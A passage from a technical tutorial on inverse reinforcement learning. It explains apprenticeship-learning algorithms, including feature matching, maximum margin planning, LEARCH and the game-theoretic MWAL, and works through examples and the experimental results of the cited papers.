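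Over 40 runs with exact feature expectations, the two versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. A second test averaged results over 20 grids and varied the number of demonstrated trajectories from one to 100,000. The comparison methods all copied actions. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere, and two others learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the demonstrator's return after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng told it which regions carried rewards.

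The set-up favoured the algorithm in three ways. The algorithm's features matched the true reward exactly. Its solver had the exact transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. The reported score was that of the best policy on the list, and picking out that policy requires the true reward or a good judge. The experiment is still good evidence that a compact reward takes less data to learn than a policy for 16,384 cells.

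In the driving simulator, the solver worked on a coarser, discretised version of the road. After 30 rounds for each style, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection. They report that it reproduced the style every time, but there was no true reward to score it against. The feature expectations differ somewhat for the "nasty" style, where the demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and had a collision score of 0.117, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent there and had a collision score of 0.133. On the six features whose values they report, the learned policy's return under its own weights is 0.081, against 0.078 for the demonstrator. This is consistent with the algorithm, because the solver searches for the best policy under the current reward and not for a copy of the demonstrator.

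### The cost of solving a full problem every round

With a known model, it is often practical to solve for the best policy repeatedly. Zahavy and colleagues note that policy iteration on discounted problems takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. Without a model, the learner has to explore. On a trip with 20 junctions and two exits at each, it may have to search more than a million destinations for the only one with a reward, because nothing along the way indicates which it is.

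*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of example to prove that, for some problems with T steps and |A| actions, standard IRL needs on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions before the gap between its policy's return and the demonstrator's falls to half the maximum return. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search may also have to start again in the next round, because the reward can move to another destination.

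A standard solver spends all this effort without using the good route that the demonstrator has already shown. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that even if the reward is high only along the demonstrated path, the learner must still try the other paths to find out that they score badly.

### Starting from the demonstrator's states

Swamy and colleagues' remedy is to start the learner partway through the task, in a state that the demonstrator visited at a randomly chosen time step. The learner tries a random action and then follows its current policy to the end. The total reward from that action onward measures how good it was. A second version learns the last step first and works backwards. In both versions, the learner only has to choose well in states the demonstrator visited, and the number of interactions per round grows with T³|A|² instead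 of |A|ᵀ.

When training starts from the demonstrator's states, however, early mistakes can compound, as in behavioural cloning, so an average training error of ε̄ can lead to a loss of up to ε̄T² over the trip. Training from ordinary starting states keeps the loss proportional to T. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes both kinds of start. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found strong policies faster than standard IRL in four of five simulated environments. An even mix worked best for walking and running robots, while starting only from the demonstrator's states worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

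This method finds a policy that competes with others that visit similar states to the demonstrator, rather than the strongest rival overall. It can miss a much better policy that visits different states, but this does not matter for imitation. Swamy and colleagues proved that it is enough to do as well as the demonstrator under each reward in turn. We can see why from the argument about distances above, which only requires the new rival to score at least as high as the demonstrator, not to be the best policy of all. Ren and colleagues weakened the requirement further. The learner only has to match the demonstrator on average over the sequence of rewards, and its final loss is at most its average shortfall plus a term that shrinks to zero as the reward updates continue.

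Placing the learner in a chosen state is easy in most simulators but rarely possible with a real car. Ren and colleagues offer two methods for when it isn't possible. HyPE trains the learner's estimates of future reward on a mixture of its own trips and the demonstrator's, so it learns about good states before it can reach them. HyPER also fits a model of the environment to both sets of trips and resets the learner inside that model. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) takes a similar approach, and also uses the demonstrator's next action when estimating the value of demonstrated states.

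On simulated locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, Ren and colleagues' two methods, HyPE and HyPER, approached the demonstrator's return sooner than FILTER and four other baselines. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, every earlier interactive method, including FILTER, scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but did worse than behavioural cloning, while HyPER beat cloning without any resets in the real environment. Swamy and colleagues had reported record results for FILTER on such mazes, but Ren and colleagues disclose that the strongest of those runs also trained on the demonstrator's data. Resets alone therefore don't explain the record.

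*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) extends resets to states from other recorded data, with learners in mind that cannot match the demonstrator.

### Updating the policy only partly

Another way to save computation is to improve the policy a little in each round instead of solving for the best one. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) does this by reversing the order of the search. It holds the learner's policy fixed, finds the reward under which that policy falls furthest short of the demonstrator, and takes one step to improve the policy under that reward. If the reward weights have length at most 1, finding this reward needs no search, because the worst weights point from the learner's feature expectations to the demonstrator's.

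A search that takes small steps can get stuck at a local optimum. Ho and colleagues compared their method on 64×64 gridworlds with a linear programme that finds the global optimum. Their policies performed at least 98 per cent as well as the linear programme's. On a grid with 65,536 states, their method took about 4 minutes and the linear programme about 10. They used exact gradients, which can't be computed for large problems. Results were mixed on a harder driving task with 610 sensor readings. The learned "evasive" driver averaged 110 km/h, while the human averaged 150.

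*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) updates the policy and the reward by one small step each after every trip. The policy step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Q(s,a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and η is the step size. A bonus for rarely tried actions keeps the learner exploring.

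The learner is judged while it is still learning, by its total shortfall against the demonstrator over K trips, under whichever reward makes that total largest. For finitely many states and actions, the total is at most a term that grows as √K plus a term proportional to K that depends on the number of demonstrations. The limit on the average shortfall per trip therefore falls towards a floor as K grows, and only more demonstrations can lower that floor. In simulated control tasks, a neural-network version did about as well as Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, which also updates the policy in small steps.

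Many methods only partly optimise the policy between reward updates. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses a method that runs one round of policy iteration per reward update, and describes an earlier method that takes several steps of a standard learning algorithm.

### Methods that need no planning

Comparing actions instead of whole policies makes the inner minimisation almost free, because the strongest competing action in a state is just the one with the highest score. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, learn a score q(s,a) that puts the demonstrator's action ahead of every other by a fixed margin. They minimise

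average over demonstrated states of { maxₐ [q(s,a) + l(s,a)] − q(s,a_E) } + λ × average over recorded transitions of | q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′,a′) |

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, l is 0 for that action and 1 for any other, and s′ is the state that followed s.

The first part is ordinary large-margin classification, which does not account for where actions lead. The second part adds the dynamics. If q(s,a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s, the expression between the bars estimates the immediate reward. Penalising its size favours rewards that are zero in most places and links the scores of successive states. The penalty also makes the problem non-convex, so the method may not find the best solution.

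Piot and colleagues tested their method on a highway simulator with five demonstrated trajectories at a time. It beat plain classification and two IRL methods, but the solver that turned the IRL methods' rewards into policies failed to converge on so little data. When they added 100 short trajectories of random driving, one of the IRL methods did about as well as theirs, so the IRL methods' earlier losses were probably due more to the solver than to the learned rewards.

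Two other approaches avoid the loop between reward and policy. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) optimises over the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Returns are linear in these numbers, so solving a single convex problem gives the policy without first learning a reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does recover a reward. It fits a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, to the demonstrator's actions and measures how the log probability changes with the action. Assuming the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, this equals the change in long-term value, from which the method recovers the reward.

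### What happens when the search misses a rival

Suppose the solver returns a policy that isn't the best one under r. The computed margin is J(π_E, r) − J(found, r), and the true worst-case margin is J(π_E, r) − J(best, r). The computed margin exceeds the true one by the solver's shortfall, J(best, r) − J(found, r). This is never negative, so a weak search can only make the reward look better than it is.

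The error also affects which reward the algorithm chooses. If the solver in the example can't learn to control a very fast car, it never finds A, the fast and uncomfortable rival. With only B and C on the list, the algorithm chooses the speed-heavy weights from the last section, (0.970, 0.243), and computes a margin of 0.485. But A's return under those weights is 0.970, against 0.728 for the demonstrator, so the true worst-case margin is −0.243. A stronger solver that later optimised this reward would produce a policy like A.

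Abbeel and Ng write that approximate solvers pose no special difficulties for their method. That is reasonable if the designer can bound the solver's error, since the bound then carries over to the margin. But Ho and colleagues warn that performance can drop sharply when the inner problems are not solved to optimality, and that the competing methods then lose even the guarantee of a local optimum. This warning is more relevant in practice, because large neural-network solvers rarely have a useful error bound.

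The shortcuts based on the demonstrator's states preserve the guarantee about the policy, because imitation needs only rivals that match the demonstrator, but they don't preserve the worst-case margin, which depends on the best policy anywhere. A learner that searches only near the demonstrated route may never find a policy like D, or a way of exploiting the reward far from that route. The learned reward is then least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it was supposed to help most. Running a stronger solver from scratch on the final reward, starting from ordinary states, provides a partial check. If the solver finds a better rival, the estimated margin was too high. If it finds none, the estimate is still only an upper limit, unless the solver can prove that its policy is optimal.

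## What if the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Searching harder for rival policies helps only if the demonstrator scores higher than all of them under some reward. People often take longer routes than they need to or brake too often, so a good solver can find a policy like D, which beats the demonstrator on both speed and comfort. The only feasible weights are then all zero.

Requiring a positive margin rules out even zero weights. Suppose the demonstrator has to beat A and B by at least 1 each, and D by at least 0.1. The margins over A and B sum to 0.2(w₁ + w₂), which must be at least 2, so w₁ + w₂ must be at least 10. The margin over D is −0.1(w₁ + w₂), so w₁ + w₂ must also be at most −1. No weights satisfy both conditions.

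In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) kept the required margins but allowed the weights to fall short of them, with a penalty for any shortfall. They developed the method, maximum margin planning (MMP), for robots that plan routes across a map.

### A margin that grows with the loss

A policy's visits, ρ(π), are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. The matrix F lists the features of every state-action pair, so the policy's feature expectations are μ(π) = Fρ(π). MMP also gives every pair a loss of zero or more. The vector l lists these losses, so the policy's total loss is L(π) = l·ρ(π).

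The simplest loss is 0 for pairs on the demonstrated path and 1 for all others, which counts the steps a rival takes off the path. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this loss, so that a path close to the demonstration loses little. The demonstrator must then beat each rival by at least that rival's loss:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

This deals with the earlier problem of near-copies of the demonstrator. A driver who follows A on one trip in a hundred and the demonstrator on the rest has a hundredth of A's loss, so the required margin shrinks by the same factor as the actual margin.

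### Slack variables and the hinge form

MMP learns from n examples, each with its own map, start, goal and demonstration. Example i has a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which the weights may miss the required margins. The problem is to

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·μ_E,i + ζᵢ ≥ max over π of { w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) } for every example i

Each example needs only one constraint, because a constraint that holds for the policy with the largest right-hand side also holds for all the others. The penalty on ‖w‖² stops the weights from meeting the margins just by growing.

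Minimising the slacks makes each one exactly equal to the largest shortfall in its example. We can therefore substitute the shortfall for ζᵢ and drop the constraints:

c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over π of { w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) } − w·μ_E,i ]

This is called the hinge form, after the hinge loss used in support vector machines. Each bracket is zero when the demonstration meets every margin, and positive otherwise. The original version also allows squared slacks and a separate weight for each example.

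If A, B and C each have a loss of 1, D has a loss of 0.1, and λ = 0.1, the best weights are (1, 1).

| Rival | Required margin (loss) | Actual margin at (1, 1) | Shortfall at (1, 1) | Shortfall at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The slack is the largest shortfall, 0.8, and the penalty on the weights is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Zero weights have a slack of 1 and no penalty, so they lose. To see that nothing beats 0.9, mix A and B with a fair coin. The mixture has a loss of 1 and the margin over it is 0.1(w₁ + w₂), so the objective is at least

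1 − 0.1(w₁ + w₂) + 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) = 0.9 + 0.05[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

Under the learned reward, D has a return of 1.4, the demonstrator 1.2, and A and B 1.0 each. No sensible reward could make the demonstrator optimal, but it scores well above the two extreme drivers. A planner that uses this reward will choose D.

Gammelli and colleagues say that the slack variables make an informative reward possible when the demonstrator is imperfect. In this example, the losses must also be unequal. The mixture of half D and a quarter each of A and B matches the demonstrator on both features, so the margin over it is zero whatever the weights. If all four rivals had a loss of 1, the mixture would too, so the slack could never fall below 1 and zero weights would again be the best answer. With D's loss at 0.1, the mixture's loss is only 0.55, which leaves room for other weights to do better than zero.

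### Training the planner by running it

Ratliff and colleagues first write the problem as one quadratic programme, with a constraint for every state-action pair in every example. Solving it is at least as hard as solving the linear programme for a single MDP, and is impractical on large maps. They therefore minimise the hinge form directly, using the fast planners robots already have.

The hinge form is convex, but it has kinks where the strongest rival changes, and an ordinary gradient does not exist there. A subgradient takes its place. It is the slope of any flat surface that touches the function at that point and lies nowhere above it. For MMP, one subgradient is

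g = λw + (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ)

where ρᵢ holds the demonstration's visits and ρᵢ* the visits of the best plan when the loss counts as extra reward. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. In each example, add the loss to the current reward and run the planner to get ρᵢ*.
3. Compute g from the difference in visits.
4. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size. If the planner needs positive costs, as the common path-finding algorithm A* does, move w to the nearest weights that provide them.
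5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Training raises the weights of features that the demonstration meets more often than the plan does, and lowers the weights of those it meets less often. During training, the added loss makes departures from the demonstration score better than they would under the reward alone. Once training ends, the planner uses the reward without the added loss.

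In the example, A, B and C tie in the first round. If the planner returns A and α = 1, the weights move to (−0.4, 0.6), which favours comfort too much, and the planner next returns B. The weights then become (0.24, 0.14). The planner keeps alternating between A and B, and the weights eventually switch between about (1.26, 0.74) and (0.74, 1.26), on either side of the solution (1, 1).

This matches the convergence theorem. If the step size is constant and at most 1/λ, and no subgradient near the solution w* is longer than G, then after t steps

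‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αG²/λ

Only the first term shrinks, at a geometric rate, so the weights approach a region around the solution and may stay at its edge. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the weights reach the solution, but more slowly.

### Why the margin should depend on the loss

A small slack guarantees that the planner's loss is small. Under the learned reward, the planner's chosen policy has at least the demonstrator's return, so its shortfall from the required margin is at least its loss. The slack is at least as large as that shortfall, and so at least as large as the loss.

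Ratliff and colleagues use this to analyse a robot that meets one map after another. It plans a path on each map, then sees the correct path and updates its weights. Suppose that, in hindsight, a single weight vector w* would have met every loss-scaled margin without slack. With features of bounded size and a suitable λ, the total loss over n maps then grows at most in proportion to

‖w*‖ √( n(1 + ln n) )

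so the average loss per map tends to zero. Demonstrators who make mistakes usually rule out such a w*. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, therefore extended the bound to any w* by adding its total slack. The result can be very loose. In the example, the slack under (1, 1) is 0.8, although the planner chooses D and loses only 0.1.

Suppose instead that the demonstrator's path had to beat every other path by the same margin of 1. The slack would still be at least 1 whenever the planner chose a different path, but a slack of 1 could mean one wrong cell or a thousand. To bound the total loss, we would have to multiply the slack by the largest loss possible on the map, so the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

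The 2007 paper also compares the two kinds of margin experimentally, though on handwritten words rather than policies. Over ten runs, each with 600 training words and 5,500 test words, the loss-scaled margin gave noticeably fewer test errors than the fixed margin. A third method, with no margin, overfitted quickly.

### Route planning from overhead images

In the 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues divided maps into cells and let the planner move from each cell to any of its eight neighbours. The first test used features from a satellite image and a single demonstrated path for each style of route. In a region it had not trained on, the planner kept to roads if the demonstrated path had followed the road, and kept to the trees if the path had stayed under cover.

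The second test used laser measurements from a helicopter. The learned routes often matched the teacher's in new regions, and where they differed they still avoided buildings and grass. A classifier trained to predict the next cell was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, 85 per cent accuracy would give a 4 per cent chance of twenty correct moves in a row. Costs learned from hand-labelled regions also led to much worse routes, although the person labelling them had already seen MMP's cost maps.

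These rewards were weighted sums of features, which is a serious restriction when the features are crude. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006), gave MMP only a greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best weighted sum had almost the same cost everywhere, so the planner drove nearly straight to the goal. Their extension, MMPBoost, builds new features in four steps:

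1. Fit the weights to the current features and plan with the loss added.
2. Label the cells on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
3. Train a classifier to predict these labels from the original features.
4. Use the classifier's output on every cell as a new feature, and start again.

The first feature MMPBoost learned from the greyscale image mostly detected roads, and the resulting routes matched human ones well. In the same paper's test on 301 examples of off-road driving, MMPBoost started from the robot's existing features. Within a few rounds, its average loss was lower than that of a system engineers had spent weeks tuning.

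Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search* (2009), present a simpler successor called LEARCH, which adjusts the logarithm of the cost so that costs stay positive. They used the maps it learned for more than 600 km of monitored driving by Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot. On held-out paths drawn by a colleague, the learned maps had an average loss of 0.551, against 0.675 for a hand-tuned map. On two courses driven with both kinds of map, the learned maps led to slightly longer routes, but the total cost measured by the robot's own sensors was 23 per cent lower on one and 15 per cent lower on the other. Two courses are a small sample, but the robot was driving on real terrain and the sensors' cost measure did not come from the learned map.

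### Demonstrations that no reward can explain

Slack keeps the problem solvable, but a bad demonstration still affects the weights. *Learning to Search* describes a person who draws a path much too wide around an obstacle, across uniform grass. Suppose the path crosses 12 cells of grass and the shortest route crosses 10. If each cell of grass carries a positive penalty, the demonstrated path's total is two cells' worth higher than the shortest route's, and the gap closes only when the penalty is zero. Each update therefore lowers the penalty for grass, which can worsen the fit to other demonstrations that avoided grass for good reason.

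Ratliff and colleagues tried two fixes. The first rescales the visit counts of the planned and demonstrated paths to the same size before subtracting them, so that on uniform grass they cancel and the reward for grass doesn't change. The second replaces the demonstration with the path that has the highest reward inside a corridor around it, so small wobbles no longer matter. Both lowered the loss on held-out paths, provided the corridor was not too wide. The corridor makes the problem non-convex, but they found this did little harm with more than a few examples.

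More data does not always help either. Suppose a driver chooses among three separate routes on 40, 30 and 30 per cent of otherwise identical trips, and every route the driver did not take on a trip has a loss of 1. Scoring the first route higher than the others by a small amount *a* reduces the slack by *a* on 40 per cent of trips and increases it by *a* on the other 60 per cent. The average slack rises by 0.2*a*, so the best choice is to score all three routes equally, even though the driver takes the first most often.

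Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach proved in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2021) that max-margin methods have this weakness in general. With more than two options, training on unlimited data is guaranteed to find the option with the lowest expected loss only if the loss function satisfies a restrictive condition. Distances along a tree satisfy it. With other distances, training still finds the best option if one option has a probability of at least one half. MMP is therefore safer with demonstrators who make occasional mistakes than with those whose choices vary widely.

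*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) tests MMP on the routes of real drivers in nine metropolitan areas. With a weighted sum of features as the reward, the LEARCH version of MMP reproduced 42.4 per cent of driving routes exactly, no better than the 42.7 per cent from travel times with hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, it beat those penalties by 46.9 to 44.8 per cent. Giving every road segment its own parameter raised LEARCH's driving score to 48.5 per cent, so the crude reward was a large part of the problem. But Barnes and colleagues also say MMP lacks robustness to real-world noise, and the probabilistic methods they tested scored higher with both kinds of reward.

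### Choosing the loss

The learned weights depend on the chosen loss, even when the driver and the rivals stay the same. In the example, the weights are (1, 1) when D's loss is 0.6 or less, (0.5, 0.5) when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1.

Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, give a geometric reason for one choice of margin. When at least one cost function fits all the data, they pick the one with the greatest angular distance from the boundary of the set of cost functions that fit. They then relax this rule for inconsistent data, and in special cases the result is the kind of loss-scaled problem that MMP solves.

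Every such loss also treats the demonstration as the correct answer. D is better than the demonstrator on both features, yet its loss is positive, so training counts resemblance to D as an error. The planner chooses D in the example only because any reward that favoured the demonstrator would rank A or B too highly. When a reward can reproduce a mistake, MMP will tend to learn the mistake. *Learning to Search* mentions people who draw paths too close to obstacles, which wrongly implies that obstacles carry little penalty.

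A designer who knows about a mistake can correct for it by adding information that the demonstrations lack. Ratliff and colleagues suggest giving extra loss to actions known to be poor, penalising the weights' distance from a prior guess instead of from zero, or requiring the learned reward to penalise one kind of terrain at least twice as heavily as another.

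## What changes when reward and policy are treated as opponents in a game?

Designers often know whether a feature is good or bad without knowing how much it matters. For example, a faster or more comfortable trip is better, other things being equal. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this knowledge to find policies that can do better than the demonstrator. They treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses a reward and the other chooses a policy.

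They define every feature so that more of it is better, and allow only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The reward player picks the weights w to make the demonstrator look as good as possible. The policy player picks a policy π to close the gap or get ahead. The policy player's score is its lead over the demonstrator,

lead = w·μ(π) − w·μ_E

which is the preference margin with the sign reversed. The reward player's score is minus this amount. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

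### Does it matter who moves first?

The player who moves second can see the other's choice and exploit it. If the reward player moves first, the policy player answers with the best policy for the chosen reward weights, which is the inner minimisation of the original objective. If the policy player moves first, the reward player puts all the weight on the feature where that policy does worst.

Suppose only A, B and C are available in the speed-and-comfort example, and the policy player must move first by committing to one of them. The reward player can then choose weights that put the demonstrator 0.6 ahead of A or B, but only 0.4 ahead of C, so the policy player picks C. If the reward player moves first, its best choice is equal weights, which put the demonstrator only 0.1 ahead of A or B, so the policy player trails by 0.3 less than when it moves first. But if the policy player may toss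 a fair coin between A and B, it trails by 0.1 on average whatever the weights, and does equally well moving first or second.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this holds for every game of this kind:

max over w { min over π of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) } = min over π { max over w of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) }

The theorem needs mixed policies and a set of rewards that is convex and compact (bounded and including its boundary). The earlier equality between the best margin and the distance to the rivals' convex hull is the same result when the length of w is limited.

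Syed and Schapire write v* for the lead over the demonstrator that the policy player can guarantee, so the best worst-case margin is −v*. By the minimax theorem, v* is the same if the reward player chooses the weights first. Some available policy is then optimal for those weights, and its return is at least the demonstrator's, so v* is never negative.

### A protected policy and an undetermined reward

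When D is available again, its feature expectations of (0.7, 0.7) put it 0.1 ahead of the demonstrator under every allowed choice of weights. No other policy or mixture can guarantee as much. D's leads on speed and comfort add up to 0.2, and those of A, B and C add up to less than zero, so any other mixture leads by less than 0.1 on at least one feature. The value of the game is therefore v* = 0.1, and the policy player chooses D.

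Any weights for which D remains the best policy solve the reward player's problem. A scores higher than D when the weight on speed exceeds 0.7, and B does when that weight is below 0.3. Every w with both entries between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore has the same worst-case margin, −0.1. One of these rewards gives speed more than twice the weight of comfort, and another does the reverse.

The guarantee applies only to the policy, not to the reward. Suppose a designer discards the policy, keeps the reward (0.7, 0.3) and later runs a solver on it. A and D tie at 0.7 under this reward, so the solver may return A. If passengers turn out to care only about comfort, A does 0.6 worse than the demonstrator.

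Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, propose choosing among tied rewards by penalising the squared distance from a prior guess, multiplied by a factor α. If we apply this to the example with a guess of (0.8, 0.2), any positive α up to 2.5 selects (0.7, 0.3), the tied reward closest to the guess. A larger α moves the first weight past 0.7, where A becomes the best policy. The penalty settles the choice, but the quality of the result depends on the guess. In theory, the penalty also requires more computation, since their limit on the number of rounds gains a term that grows with the cube of the number of states.

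### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Writing out the whole game would take one column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire avoid this with a method that Freund and Schapire developed for very large games. It stores one weight per feature and leaves the search over policies to an ordinary solver. Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), runs for a fixed number of rounds T:

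1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations and give all k features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. For each feature i, compute Gᵢ = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ(π) − μ_E,i) + 2]/4. This number lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the further the policy is ahead of the demonstrator on that feature.
4. Multiply each weight wᵢ by β raised to the power Gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
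5. Repeat from step 2. After T rounds, return the mixture that follows each of the T policies with equal probability.

Since β is less than 1, weight shifts from the features on which the learner is furthest ahead to those on which it lags. The next policy then has to do better on the features where earlier policies were weak.

In the example, D is the best policy for equal weights. It is 0.1 ahead on both features, so the weights stay the same and the solver returns D in every round. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ended up following C on one trip in five because it aims to match the demonstrator.

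The starting weights can affect the reward without affecting the policy. If we start from (0.9, 0.1), the solver returns A, which is ahead on speed and behind on comfort, so weight moves towards comfort. With small enough steps, the weights stop moving just after the weight on speed falls below 0.7, when D becomes the best policy. If we start from (0.1, 0.9), they stop just after the weight on speed rises above 0.3. Both runs settle on D, and the early policies' share of the mixture shrinks as T grows.

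With high probability, the final mixture satisfies

return of the mixture ≥ return of the demonstrator + v* − ε

provided there are enough demonstrations and

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

where ε′ is ε/3 if all the other calculations are exact. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this one is one-sided and limits only how much worse the learner can be. Errors in the solver do limited damage, because a solver that falls short by at most ε_P in each round adds at most ε_P to ε.

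MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's grows with k ln k. The saving depends on having many features. If ε is a tenth of the largest possible return, both formulas give about 11,000 rounds for fifteen features, but for 1,000 features MWAL's gives about 28,000 and Abbeel and Ng's about 1.15 million. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations is also smaller by a factor of k, but they believe the same analysis would apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

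If the transition probabilities are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating them from the demonstrations. In the estimated model, any state-action pair that the demonstrator rarely visits leads to a dead state. This stops the learner from relying on parts of the environment that the demonstrations barely cover, but it also rules out good policies that go there.

### The signs and units of the features

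The learner can beat the demonstrator only because the designer has supplied the sign of each feature. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. If we do this for speed and comfort, D is 0.1 ahead on speed but 0.1 behind on negative speed, and the reward player can put all the weight on negative speed. The game's value falls to zero, and only a policy that matches the demonstrator on both features is guaranteed to do no worse. The mixture of four parts D to one part C is again one of the solutions.

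Changing a feature's units can also change the recommended policy, even when nobody's preferences have changed, as Syed (2010) shows in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*. Suppose we halve every comfort score. D's lead on comfort falls to 0.05, while its lead on speed is still 0.1. The policy player can now raise its smaller lead by following B, the comfortable rival, on one trip in seventeen, which makes both leads about 0.059.

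The method is meant to spare the designer from weighing features against each other, but choosing the scales brings back some of that work. Any policy with a positive value still beats the demonstrator on every feature.

### Driving with a good, a bad or no demonstrator

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. Three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

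| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

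In the last row, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable weights. The resulting policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

By these measures, MWAL learned the same behaviour from the bad demonstrator as from no demonstrator. The improvement therefore came from the features, which already encoded that collisions and grass are bad. The fast demonstrator did influence the result, because MWAL kept that demonstrator's speed even though this caused some collisions. The experiment illustrates the theory, but it used three well-chosen features in one small simulator, so it is weak evidence about problems where it is harder to know whether each feature is good or bad.

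### Solving the game as one linear programme

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed the repeated rounds. Their variables are a policy's discounted visits ρ(s,a) to each state-action pair. Visits are consistent with the environment if, for every state s,

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = probability of starting in s + γ Σ over s′,a of ρ(s′,a) × P(s | s′,a)

and no ρ(s,a) is negative. Under these constraints, the programme maximises a number b that is no larger than the learner's lead on any feature. Each lead is linear in the visits, so standard software can solve the problem, and the largest b is v*.

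The solution ρ converts directly into a single policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a)/Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′). Applying the same formula to the average visits of several policies gives one policy with the same feature expectations as their mixture. This policy randomises at every step, and the expectations match because its action probabilities depend on how often each original policy visits the state.

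Syed and colleagues measured how long each algorithm took to reach 95 per cent of the demonstrator's return on gridworlds, averaged over ten trials. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear programme took 11 seconds, and MWAL, using policy iteration as its solver, took 1,402 seconds. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 features, they took 589 and 1,470 seconds respectively. However, the linear programme needs a full model of the environment.

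The linear programme was faster than MWAL but produced worse policies when the demonstrator was far from optimal. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues scored policies under 10,000 random weightings of speed, collisions and staying on the road. A demonstrator who cared only about speed averaged 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear programme's policy and 9.83 for MWAL's. The ranking was the same when the demonstrator cared only about collisions or only about staying on the road.

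The difference comes from ties. Nobody can beat the fastest driver on speed, so v* is zero, and every policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other features is a solution. The linear programme may return any of these policies, whereas MWAL tends to keep improving the other features. Syed's thesis shows that if the best achievable leads differ from feature to feature, MWAL must maximise the smallest lead, then the second smallest, and so on. Syed also constructs games with ties in which MWAL fails to do this, so its better driving scores aren't guaranteed in general.

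### Why answering the last move can cycle

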